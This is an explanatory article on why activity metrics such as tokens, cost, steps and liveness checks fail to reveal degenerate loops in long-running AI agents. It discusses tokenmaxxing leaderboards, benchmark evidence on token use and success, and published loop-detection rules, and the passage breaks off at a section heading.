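# Activity metrics that hide degenerate loops in long-running autonomous agents

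## What a long-running agent does and what its dashboard counts

According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the startup Andon Labs gave four AI models a radio station each, with $20 to start and control over the songs, schedule and money. The models ran the stations for six months. One station broadcast all day for weeks while nearly every segment followed the same template.

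The system behind each station was an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Agents now do this for hours or months, often with nobody reading their output as they work. OpenAI's announcement of Symphony, a service that takes tasks from a software team's issue tracker and starts a coding agent on each one, described engineers who no longer spend time supervising individual sessions. Operators instead mostly watch activity metrics, which are counts of how much an agent has done, regardless of what the work contains. These counts can keep rising after an agent enters a degenerate loop, in which it keeps repeating text, reasoning or actions without producing new information or progress. Progress here means change that brings the assigned goal closer or yields information needed to reach it.

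### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about four characters of English. Providers bill by the token, which is one reason nearly every monitoring system counts them.

The model produces text by next-token prediction, which means it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or the output reaches a length limit.

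There are several ways to do the picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input should lead to the same continuation. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z_i*. With temperature *T*, the probability of that token is

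p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens were possible after "The test run ended with an", namely "error", "exception" and "empty", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "error" has a probability of about 67%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches certainty. The formula itself breaks down at exactly zero, since it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

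### The agent's cycle

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it carries out some of that text as actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

Codex first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note on permissions, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request to run a program with stated arguments. Here the call is a command that prints the README file. Codex runs the command and receives the file's text, called the observation. It then appends the call and the observation to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which responds again. One such pass is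 a step. The steps continue until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case to report that it has added the diagram. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the cycle starts again with everything so far still in the prompt.

The cycle continues for as long as the model requests tool calls, so developers usually add an outside limit, such as a maximum number of steps, a timeout or a budget. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that no effective limit covered, and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, and sent it a longer history each time. The researchers deliberately excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the source code.

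Even with limits, an agent can work for a very long time if something keeps restarting it. *Symphony Service Specification* (tuannvm, 2026) reproduces the draft rules for OpenAI's Symphony service. By default, Symphony allows a worker 20 turns on a task, where a turn is a run of steps that ends in a message. When the worker exits normally, Symphony waits about a second, checks the issue tracker again, and can start another session if the task is still open.

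### Why the history gets too long

Each step resends the earlier prompt with new items at the end, so the input grows throughout the run. If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, mostly observation, step *n* reads 10,000 + 2,000(*n* − 1) tokens. The hundredth step reads 208,000 tokens, and the hundred steps together read 10.9 million, although the agent has gathered only about 200,000 tokens of new material. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin acknowledges this for the data that Codex sends, and explains that caching makes computation grow roughly linearly because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

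Caching does not change the other limit, which is the model's context window. Every model has one, and it is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time, counting both the prompt and the answer. In spring 2026, *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) listed OpenAI models with windows of between 128,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. The agent in the example would exceed the smallest of these windows after about 60 steps.

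The usual remedy is context compression, which replaces the older history with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a threshold. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, but Vaughan puts them at about 90% of the window. For a 256,000-token window, that is about 230,000 tokens, which the example agent would pass at its 112th step. An agent that runs for weeks will go through many compressions.

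Each time Codex compresses its context, it keeps one summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the most recent user messages, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026). It discards the model's earlier replies, the results of its tool calls and the contents of the files it has read. In the README task, the model would lose the text of the file and have to rely on the summary or read the file again. It may also lose the record of a failed attempt, and the agent can then repeat that attempt. The operator's counters are outside the context window, so compression doesn't reset them.

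### What monitoring systems record

Most of what operators see about an agent comes from telemetry, the measurements a program sends out about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data, has draft rules for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* says software must record how long each operation takes and should record the tokens used where it can readily count them. If a provider distinguishes between tokens used and tokens billed, the rules call for the billed number. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers the record of each agent run, labels token counts and the temperature setting "Recommended". It labels the messages that went into the model "Opt-In", so the record includes them only if somebody turns them on.

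Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, follows a similar pattern. It keeps running totals of sessions, tokens, cost, lines of code added and removed, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) and active time. It can also export a log of individual events. By default, the log records the length of a user's prompt but not its text. For each tool call, it records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output in bytes. It includes the call's arguments only if an administrator changes a setting. Dynatrace's ready-made dashboard for this data, *Claude Code agent monitoring*, shows total users, cost, tokens and sessions, as well as errors, response times, tool calls, commits and pull requests.

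Each of these signals has a proper use:

| Signal | What it measures | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model read and wrote | Billing, capacity planning |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price | Budgets, warnings about unusual sessions |
| Steps or turns | Passes through the cycle, or runs of passes | Enforcing a cap on the length of a run |
| Tool calls | Requests to each program or outside service | Finding heavily used tools, limiting load on other systems |
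| Latency | Time per model request or tool call | Finding slow services |
| Error rate | Share of requests or calls that fail | Spotting outages and broken tools |
| Tasks touched | Issues, files, commits or pull requests that the agent worked on | Reporting volume, assigning costs to projects |
| Time since last output | Seconds since the agent's latest event | Detecting crashes and hangs |

Cost is arguably a better warning signal than the other metrics. In an article on running agents in production, CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software) advises operators to raise an alarm when a session costs more than some multiple of that agent's recent average. The article reports that a sudden jump in cost almost always points to a bug, and it lists loops among the common ones. Such an alarm will catch an agent that suddenly starts calling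 a tool many times a minute, but it will miss a loop that keeps spending level.

Dashboards leave out the text for practical reasons. An agent's messages and observations may contain passwords or personal data, and text takes far more room than a number. The databases behind dashboards are also unsuited to text because they keep a separate series for every distinct label. CNCF warns that even adding a session's unique identifier as a label can crash the server once there are thousands of sessions a day. The details go instead into traces, which are step-by-step records of a session. A trace can hold everything the agent did, but a team with hundreds of sessions a day cannot read them all, so the article recommends software that flags unusual ones for a person to review.

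### Stopped, running, and running with progress

At any moment, an agent may be stopped (because it finished, crashed or froze), running and getting closer to its goal, or running without getting any closer. At the radio station, a stopped agent means silence, but a running agent puts sound on the air whether or not it is making progress.

Operators of ordinary software have long had an automatic test for whether a program has stopped. *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* documents the test used in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Every ten seconds, by default, Kubernetes sends the program a small request, and after three failures in a row it restarts the program. If the request uses HTTP, any status code from 200 to 399 counts as a success, and Kubernetes ignores the content of the reply. If the program keeps redirecting the request, Kubernetes records a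 warning after eleven redirects and marks the check as successful.

The same documentation gives "a deadlock, where an application is running, but unable to make progress" as an example of what the test can catch. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for one another forever, and the test detects this because the frozen program no longer responds. A looping agent also makes no progress, but it keeps finishing steps and starting new ones. The test misses it because the program around the agent still responds to the request as promptly as ever.

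Symphony's test is closer to the agent's own work. It records the time of each agent's latest event. According to All Things How, if more than five minutes pass without a new event, it treats the agent as inactive and schedules a retry. The specification gives such runs their own end state, "Stalled", separate from "Failed" and "TimedOut". Here too, any event resets the clock, even one that repeats the previous event.

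Both tests can distinguish a stopped agent from a running one. A stopped agent makes no progress, so a failed test is good evidence of trouble. But a running agent passes whether or not it is making progress, because the status code and timestamp look the same either way. To tell whether it is making progress, an operator has to compare its work with the goal or with its earlier work.

A limit on the time since the last output can also stop a run that is making progress. An agent that starts a forty-minute test suite may produce no events while it waits, so a five-minute limit would end the run. Symphony's operators can lengthen the limit or switch the check off, but they would then notice a real hang later or not at all.

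## Why counts of activity keep rising when work has stopped

An operator who sees an agent's token count climbing will usually assume that the agent is getting on with its task. Written out as an argument, the reasoning runs:

1. An agent that is making progress consumes tokens and steps.
2. This agent is consuming tokens and steps.
3. Therefore, this agent is making progress.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the first covers only agents that are making progress. The conclusion would follow if *only* agents making progress consumed tokens, but looping agents consume them too. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The first premise does support inferring no progress from no activity, and checks for stopped agents rely on that inference.

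Someone might defend the dashboard with a weaker claim, that a rising count makes progress more likely without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the condition for this:

odds of progress after seeing the counts = odds before × P(counts | progress) / P(counts | loop)

Suppose nine in ten running agents are making progress. Before the operator looks at an agent's activity counts, the odds that it is making progress are 9 to 1. If a looping agent is just as likely to produce those counts as one making progress, the odds are still 9 to 1 afterward. Counts help the operator detect a loop only to the extent that looping changes them.

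### What repetition does to a count

Exact repetition is the simplest case. Let *w* be a segment of an agent's log, such as the record of 40 steps, and suppose that the full log consists of *w* repeated *k* times, written *w*^k. A count is additive if the count for two segments joined together is the sum of their separate counts. Tokens, steps, tool calls and errors are all additive, so for any such count *f*,

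f(w^k) = k · f(w)

The hundredth repetition adds exactly as much to the total as the first.

The amount of distinct material in the log behaves very differently. One way to define it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A program that prints *w*^k needs a description of *w*, the number *k*, and an instruction to print *w* that many times. Writing *k* in binary takes about log₂ *k* digits, so

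K(w^k) ≤ K(w) + log₂ k + a small remainder

The remainder covers the fixed instruction and a marker for where the number ends, and it grows more slowly than the logarithm. Increasing the repetitions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies every additive count by 100 but adds only about seven bits to this description.

Real logs are less tidy because timestamps and identifiers change on every pass and a model may reword its messages, so each repetition adds some new text. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, although ordinary compression software gives an upper bound. A long description also doesn't prove progress, since a page of random characters has one too. The result still shows that an additive count can grow without limit while the log gains almost nothing new.

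### Two runs with the same dashboard

Suppose two agents each have the job of sorting a backlog of issues in a software project. At each step, the agent opens one issue and comments on it, adding 500 tokens to its log. Both runs last 400 steps and take the same time.

Run A takes 400 different steps, one on each of 400 issues. Run B takes 40 different steps, one on each of 40 issues, and then repeats that cycle nine times, leaving the same comment on each issue ten times.

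| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 400 | 400 |
| Tokens added to the log | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens reread from earlier steps | 39.9 million | 39.9 million |
| Cost of rereading at $5 per million tokens | about $200 | about $200 |
| Tasks touched, counting every visit | 400 | 400 |
| Tasks touched, counting each task once | 400 | 40 |
| Tokens in steps that differ from one another | 200,000 | 20,000 |

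The two runs cost the same because their histories are equally long at every step, assuming neither run compresses its context. Caching doesn't make Run B cheaper than the other run, even though it repeats itself, because the unchanged beginning of the prompt is the same length in both.

"Tasks touched" looks more closely related to the goal than tokens do, but a simple counter adds one for each visit, so it reaches 400 in both runs. To tell the runs apart, the software has to record which issues the agent has visited and ignore repeat visits. The count for Run B then stops at 40 after the fortieth step. This fix works only if the loop returns to the same identifiers. If Run B filed a new issue on every step, reusing the same 40 texts, each issue would have its own number and the count would climb to 400 again.

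The numbers in the first five rows are the same for both runs at every step, so any average, threshold or anomaly detector that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both. An observer therefore can't tell from the usual counts that Run B stopped producing anything new after a tenth of its steps. The comparison doesn't show that Run A is making progress, since its 400 different comments might all be useless.

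### Token use and success in benchmarks

A run that has gone wrong rarely uses exactly as many tokens as a good run, so the counts might still help tell them apart. Several studies from 2026 compare agents' token use with their success, and higher use often goes with lower success, the opposite of what people assume when they read a dashboard's rising counts as progress.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Each model attempted each problem four times, which allows a comparison between attempts by the same model on the same problem. On average, the most expensive attempt used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive attempts, the models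 repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often.

Token counts look more useful in comparisons between models. Bai and colleagues found that models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, although Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and was the least accurate. That could help someone choose a model. But an operator watching a single agent needs to know whether more tokens from *that* agent mean more progress, and the repeated attempts are better evidence for that.

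Failed runs also tend to be longer. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks that required tools, and for every model the failed runs averaged more tool calls and more rounds of generation than the successful ones. The median ratio of rounds was about two to one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which tested models as robot controllers, found a larger gap, with unsuccessful episodes averaging 591,162 tokens, about five times the 116,435 for successful ones.

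Part of this gap arises because a successful run can stop when it reaches the goal, whereas a failing run may continue until it hits a limit. Hard tasks also take more tokens and fail more often, so these figures do not show that spending tokens causes failure. But a high count is not a good sign either, since an agent that has already used far more tokens than usual is, if anything, more likely to fail. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep retrying and rereading. On the 100 problems that every model failed, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

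An agent can also look busy until it fails. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each long command-line task. Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 ended because time ran out while the agent was still active. Many of these agents had made partial progress, so the 518 timeouts are not a count of loops. Still, a check for stopped agents would presumably have flagged none of them before the deadline.

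Activity can also continue after success. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found that coding agents sometimes kept revising a solution after seeing it pass every test. The agents could see all the tests, so they had the information they needed to stop.

Token counts are only weakly linked to results, partly because most of the tokens are old text. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877.4 million. Most of that was context that the agent's software sent again at every step. An agent's design also affects how much it reads. *SREGym* (2026) tested agents that diagnose and repair failures in running computer systems. Its general coding agents loaded raw monitoring data into their context, which raised their token use without a matching rise in success.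 A specialized agent called Stratus came within six percentage points of the best result using a small fraction of the tokens.

### When companies reward the count

Run B's counts mislead the operator even though nobody is trying to inflate them. The same counts can also mislead because people have a reason to raise them, and that problem needs a different remedy.

An activity count that keeps rising after work has stopped is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The familiar version comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone sets a target, the measure may rise mainly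 because people are doing the work. Once a reward depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which often doesn't involve doing the work.

An employee can raise a token count with very little effort by starting an AI agent and leaving it running. In 2026 this became common enough to get a name, "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible. The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some kept agents working for hours to raise their numbers. The leaderboard closed in April, two days after The Information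 reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had decided to close it.

Press accounts disagree about whether the top user's 281 billion tokens is an average or a total. Munis and The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* both say this person "averaged" that number, but neither gives a period for the average. The technology site Gizmodo and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which rounds the number to 280 billion, treat it as one person's total for the 30 days.

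The figure of 281 billion tokens is very likely a 30-day total rather than a daily average. A daily average of 281 billion would come to 8.4 trillion tokens in 30 days, or 14% of the entire company's usage. As a total, it is about 0.5% of the company's usage and roughly 400 times the average employee's. Munis also estimates that the top user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, which is correct only if 281 billion is the total.

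Even as a total, the figure works out to about 108,000 tokens per second, day and night. No person could read or direct that much text, but agents resending their histories can account for it. Ten agents would reach that rate if each reread a 200,000-token history every 18 seconds.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz (*'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*, 2026) that the top of the company's leaderboard was full of throwaway work. Colleagues could see this by reading the prompts, which were available inside the company. An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, described asking AI to prototype features they didn't intend to build, prompting it a few more times, and then throwing everything away. Such a session adds to the count in the same way as one that produces a prototype somebody needs.

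In May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees, too, were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect performance reviews, but *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees believed managers were watching the numbers anyway. An unofficial target can therefore distort behavior if people suspect that it matters. Amazon closed the leaderboard, Kirorank, that month. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026).

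Amazon set out its position more fully on October 27, in a memo to its software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and similar metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But Amazon is keeping the metrics, on the grounds that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo encourages managers to find out why the lightest AI users on their teams use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users' output is rising accordingly.

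Meta has also retreated. In June, The Information (2026) reported that the company planned to limit employees' token use, and in September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

### The case for counting tokens

Amazon had some reason to keep the metric. Companies buying AI tools want to know whether anyone uses them, and many developers are reluctant to. DORA, a research program on software teams, found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all (Conaway, 2026). A public count can encourage reluctant developers to experiment. It can also help a company find its heaviest users, who may have techniques worth teaching. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, Conaway nevertheless concludes that the drawbacks of leaderboards largely outweigh these benefits.

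A token count is at least related to adoption, but it summarizes adoption poorly because a few people can dominate the total. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, and found that the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the tokens. They suggest reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, a number that does not grow when someone leaves an agent running overnight.

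A bolder claim is that people who use more tokens get more done. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". An excellent engineer might produce more and also find more uses for agents, so we can't tell from this one example how much of the difference came from the tokens.

The JetBrains data allow a better test. Agarwal and colleagues tracked the token use and commits of 404 engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so differences in skill or role between engineers could not produce the result. A week with twice the engineer's usual token use had about 10% more commits. At that rate, ten times the tokens would go with about 35% more commits, with a wide uncertainty range of 7% to 109%.

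This is compatible with the correlation Amazon found, because output did tend to rise with token use, but too loosely for anyone to infer output from token use. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers near the top of the range used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as those near the bottom. JetBrains had set no target for token use, so Goodhart's law is an unlikely explanation. Scrapping a leaderboard removes the incentive to waste tokens, but token counts would still be a poor measure of output.

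Commits are an imperfect measure of output, so comparing tokens with commits may make tokens look less informative than they are. In a companion survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, often for analysis, research or planning. Some of that work is valuable and never produces a commit. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits, but say they cannot tell how much of it was waste. A token used on a prototype that shapes a design counts the same as one used on output that somebody discards. To separate useful tokens from wasted ones, the researchers recommend recording which task each session served and linking that record to the task's outcome.

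Cost control is the strongest reason to count tokens, since tokens largely determine the bill. At JetBrains, token use over several weeks ranked engineers consistently enough to help with budgeting. Shopify also uses spending to catch faulty agents. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that the company can cut off someone's access immediately when their spending spikes within a day, and restore it if the spike was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure.

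Such a circuit breaker would miss Run B, as would the cost alarm that CNCF recommends, because Run B's spending follows the same curve as Run A's, with no jump at step 41, where the repetition begins. A fixed budget would eventually stop Run B, but it would also stop Run A at the same step.

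## When repetition is a failure and when it is work

Run B wasted its last 360 steps because nothing had changed since its first visit to each issue. If users had answered its comments, a second visit could have been useful, and the token count would have risen in the same way. To tell the two situations apart, an operator needs a definition of a loop that excludes useful repetition.

### Testing definitions on hard cases

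The simplest definition of looping, taking the same action again, would include a lot of competent work. An agent that has started a two-hour job on a server may check every few minutes whether the job has finished, which programmers call polling. An agent repairing a program runs the same test command after each edit.

This definition is too broad because it ignores what the action returns. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks for agents with tools. With its history compressed, the model repeated an earlier tool call in 35.5% of its steps. Three in ten of those repeats returned a new observation, as happens when an agent rechecks something it has changed.

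A better definition requires both the same action and the same observation. Chen and colleagues use this definition because they reason that such a step adds no new information. That is a safe assumption in a puzzle where only the agent's actions change anything, but in other settings an identical observation can still be useful.

Suppose an agent polls a job forty times, and the status is "running" until the last check, when it is "finished". By this definition, 38 of the checks are loops. Yet each check was reasonable, because the job could have finished by then. Polling becomes pointless only if the job has crashed and left its status stuck at "running".

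Rerunning a flaky test, one that sometimes fails at random on unchanged code, is a subtler case. Suppose a test has just failed, and either the code is broken and the test will always fail, or the code is fine and the test fails one time in five. If the two explanations were equally likely before the first run and the runs are independent, the chance that the code is fine is 17% after one failure, 4% after two and less than 1% after three. The second and third failures print the same message as the first but nearly settle the question, so a thirtieth would add almost nothing.

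The same reasoning applies to retrying a request after a timeout. The server may have recovered, so a few retries make sense, preferably with increasing waits between them. Checking an inbox every morning stays useful after a month without mail, because the task has no natural end and a message could arrive any day. Checking it every second takes 86,400 calls a day, almost all of them unnecessary if a same-day reply is soon enough.

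The definition can also miss wasted work. Researchers often rerun a simulation with new random seeds, the numbers that start its random number generator, and average the results. Each run has a different argument and result, so no step repeats an earlier one. But the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Going from 100 runs to 400 halves the error, while adding the same 300 runs to 10,000 reduces it by about 1.5%. If an agent keeps running simulations after the average is precise enough, the extra runs are wasted.

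Repetition can also be hard to judge in writing. A writer with a house style may open every report with a summary and use the same headings, so readers know where to look. This repetition does no harm as long as the content is new.

These cases show why a degenerate loop has to be defined as repetition that yields neither new information nor progress. Information has to count as new only if it could change what the agent should do next. Otherwise, no loop that returned a fresh timestamp would count as degenerate. What the agent could reasonably have expected also matters, so a poll that returns "running" counts as work if it might have returned "finished".

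This definition handles the hard cases better than a comparison of actions and observations, but it's harder to apply. A program can check whether two observations match, but to determine whether another simulation run could matter, it needs information about the goal and how much precision the goal requires.

### Four levels of repetition

Loops occur at different levels of an agent's work, and a check on one level can miss a loop on another.

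The most obvious kind of repetition is verbatim text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model a contest problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that "the word is the two letters in order", with slight variations, and never got any further.

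A model can also restate the same reasoning in new words. When asked how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22, the same model made an error that required the last digit to be zero, which is impossible. After its reasoning reached this contradiction, it started again, made the same error and reached the same contradiction. Pipis and colleagues counted five more rounds. Each round contained real algebra, so the text looked like work in progress. The model finally left the loop by making a different mistake, which shows that leaving a loop does not necessarily mean progress.

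At the level of actions, the agent repeats a tool call. In one CodeGym task, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, found one at row 3, column 0, and did some useful work. Then it ran the same search twice more and got the same coordinates, because it didn't mark that server as visited until afterward.

The last level is output that fills one template with changing details. An agent might post an hourly report saying it has reviewed a module, found no critical issues and will continue monitoring, with only the module's name changing. The radio station whose segments nearly all followed one template had the same problem. A weather bulletin also fills a template, but people listen to it for the details that change. Whether templated output is a loop depends on whether anyone needs those details, which is hard to determine from the text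 alone.

Within a single run, an agent can repeat itself at one level but not another. It may write a fresh justification before each identical call, so that its actions loop while its reasoning looks varied. The reverse also happens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote the same message on two consecutive turns of a cybersecurity task: the system was not responding and the agent was giving up. Each message included an attempt to call the tool that ends the task. The reasoning repeated, but the agent was trying to stop, whereas operators usually fear that a looping agent will keep going.

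### Failures that resemble loops

Deadlock is an older computing term for one way a system can fail to make progress, as when two agents each wait for the other's approval before acting. Neither takes any steps, so a check on the time since the last output would detect the problem.

In a livelock, parts of a program keep reacting to one another without making progress. Suppose one agent shortens a document to meet a length limit, and another restores the missing passages because its instructions call for completeness. Each edit makes sense given that agent's instructions, but the pair is in a degenerate loop, and neither agent's log would make the cause obvious.

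Goal drift is a gradual shift from the assigned goal to a different one. An agent that sets out to fix a login error might start tidying the login page and end up redesigning the whole site. It makes no progress on the error, but each step produces something new, so it isn't looping and a check for repetition would not detect the drift.

The infinite loops that Hou and colleagues searched for are faults in the program around the agent, which lacks an effective limit. They note that cycles are common in agent programs and often legitimate. A developer can check the code for a limit before the agent runs, but a degenerate loop is a pattern in the agent's behavior. An agent with a limit of 50 steps can waste 45 of them repeating itself, and an agent with no limit may finish in three.

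### The exact-repeat rule

To count loops automatically, researchers need a rule that a program can apply to a log. Chen and colleagues turn "same action and same observation" into such a rule. Let *a_t* be the tool call at step *t* and *o_t* the observation it returns. A function κ puts each call into a standard form, which is known as canonicalizing it. The signature of the step is the pair

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t)

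and the step is a repeat if its signature appeared earlier in the run:

s_t = 1 if x_t = x_i for some i < t, and s_t = 0 otherwise

A run contains a loop if *s_t* = 1 for at least one step. The loop rate is the share of runs that contain a loop.

The function κ removes differences in spacing and argument order, so a search with row 3 and column 0 matches one with column 0 and row 3. Observations must match byte for byte.

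Small changes to this rule have some effect on how many loops it finds. Chen and colleagues used the loops they found as training examples. From the same set of logs, they got 9,403 examples with the default rule, 9,294 without canonicalization, and 10,265 when they instead accepted observations that were at least 90% similar.

The rule catches long cycles because a repeat can come any number of steps after the original. In Run B it would flag step 41 and every step after it if the tool gave the same reply on each visit. But many issue trackers return an issue together with its comments, so Run B's own comments would make each reply longer than the last. No signature would recur, and the rule would flag nothing. A clock time or running total in the output also prevents signatures from recurring, as does rewording a search query, even if the new query returns the same results.

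The rule also flags some steps that an agent needs. Suppose an agent reads a file, context compression removes the text, and the agent reads the file again. The second reading adds no new information to the log, but it restores text that the model's context window no longer contains. One such reading is reasonable, but if each compression removes the text before the agent has used it, the agent can keep rereading the file indefinitely without making progress.

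### Other published rules

Other researchers and developers have chosen different rules, partly because they watch different levels of an agent's work. Seah and colleagues, who tested agents for a network of government AI institutes, used two rules, one of which flags an agent that calls the same tool with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns, whatever the tool returns. Their example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times. If that command moved a character across a map, the third call could have moved the character somewhere new, and the rule would still have flagged it.

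Their other rule compares consecutive passages of reasoning by Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The rule flags reasoning as stagnant when the similarity is above 75%. For text, similarity is usually the number of distinct words two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "I will run the tests again" and "I will run the tests once more" share five words out of eight, so their similarity is 62.5% and the rule misses the repetition. "After the last change, the test on line 40 now passes" and the same sentence ending in "fails" share nine words out of eleven. Their similarity is 82%, so the rule flags them even though the second reports an important change in the test result.

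Pipis and colleagues check chains of reasoning for a 30-gram (30 consecutive units, each a word or word piece) that appears at least 20 times in one response. If a model repeats a phrase of length *p* without interruption, it triggers this rule after 19*p* + 30 units. A ten-unit phrase triggers it after 220 units, and a 500-unit passage after 9,530. Text that repeats a template but changes a detail at least once in every 30 units never triggers it.

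OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, halts an agent that appears stuck. Chen and colleagues report that its main rule applies when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. An agent that alternates between two actions would not trigger that rule, so the OpenHands documentation lists a separate one for two action-observation pairs that alternate for at least six cycles. It also lists rules for an action that fails three times and for three consecutive messages without meaningful progress. Run B, which repeats a 40-step cycle, would not trigger the four-in-a-row rule or the alternation rule.

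| Rule | What it reads | When it flags a loop | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat (Chen and colleagues) | Calls and observations | One match with any earlier step | Polling | A timestamp in the output |
| Same call (Seah and colleagues) | Calls only | Three consecutive turns | Asking for the next page of a list | Two calls that alternate |
| Similar reasoning (Seah and colleagues) | Reasoning text | Jaccard similarity above 75% between consecutive steps | Similar wording with a new fact | Paraphrase |
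| Repeated sequence (Pipis and colleagues) | Text of one response | A 30-gram that appears at least 20 times | Standard wording in a long document | Paraphrase, or a template with frequent changes |
| Four in a row (OpenHands, as described by Chen and colleagues) | Calls and observations | Four consecutive identical pairs | Polling | A cycle of several different steps |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a match. A researcher counting repeats can tolerate some false alarms, but a false alarm may destroy useful work if the monitor halts the agent. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, a guide to an agent loop guard, says the guard is off by default because strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls. The guard has separate patterns for known polling tools. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, treats two calls as the same when all their inputs match,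 but developers can supply their own definition. They can also have the software only record repeats of a tool they know is harmless. These exceptions let developers apply knowledge of the task that a general rule doesn't include.

### Why loop rates from different rules are not comparable

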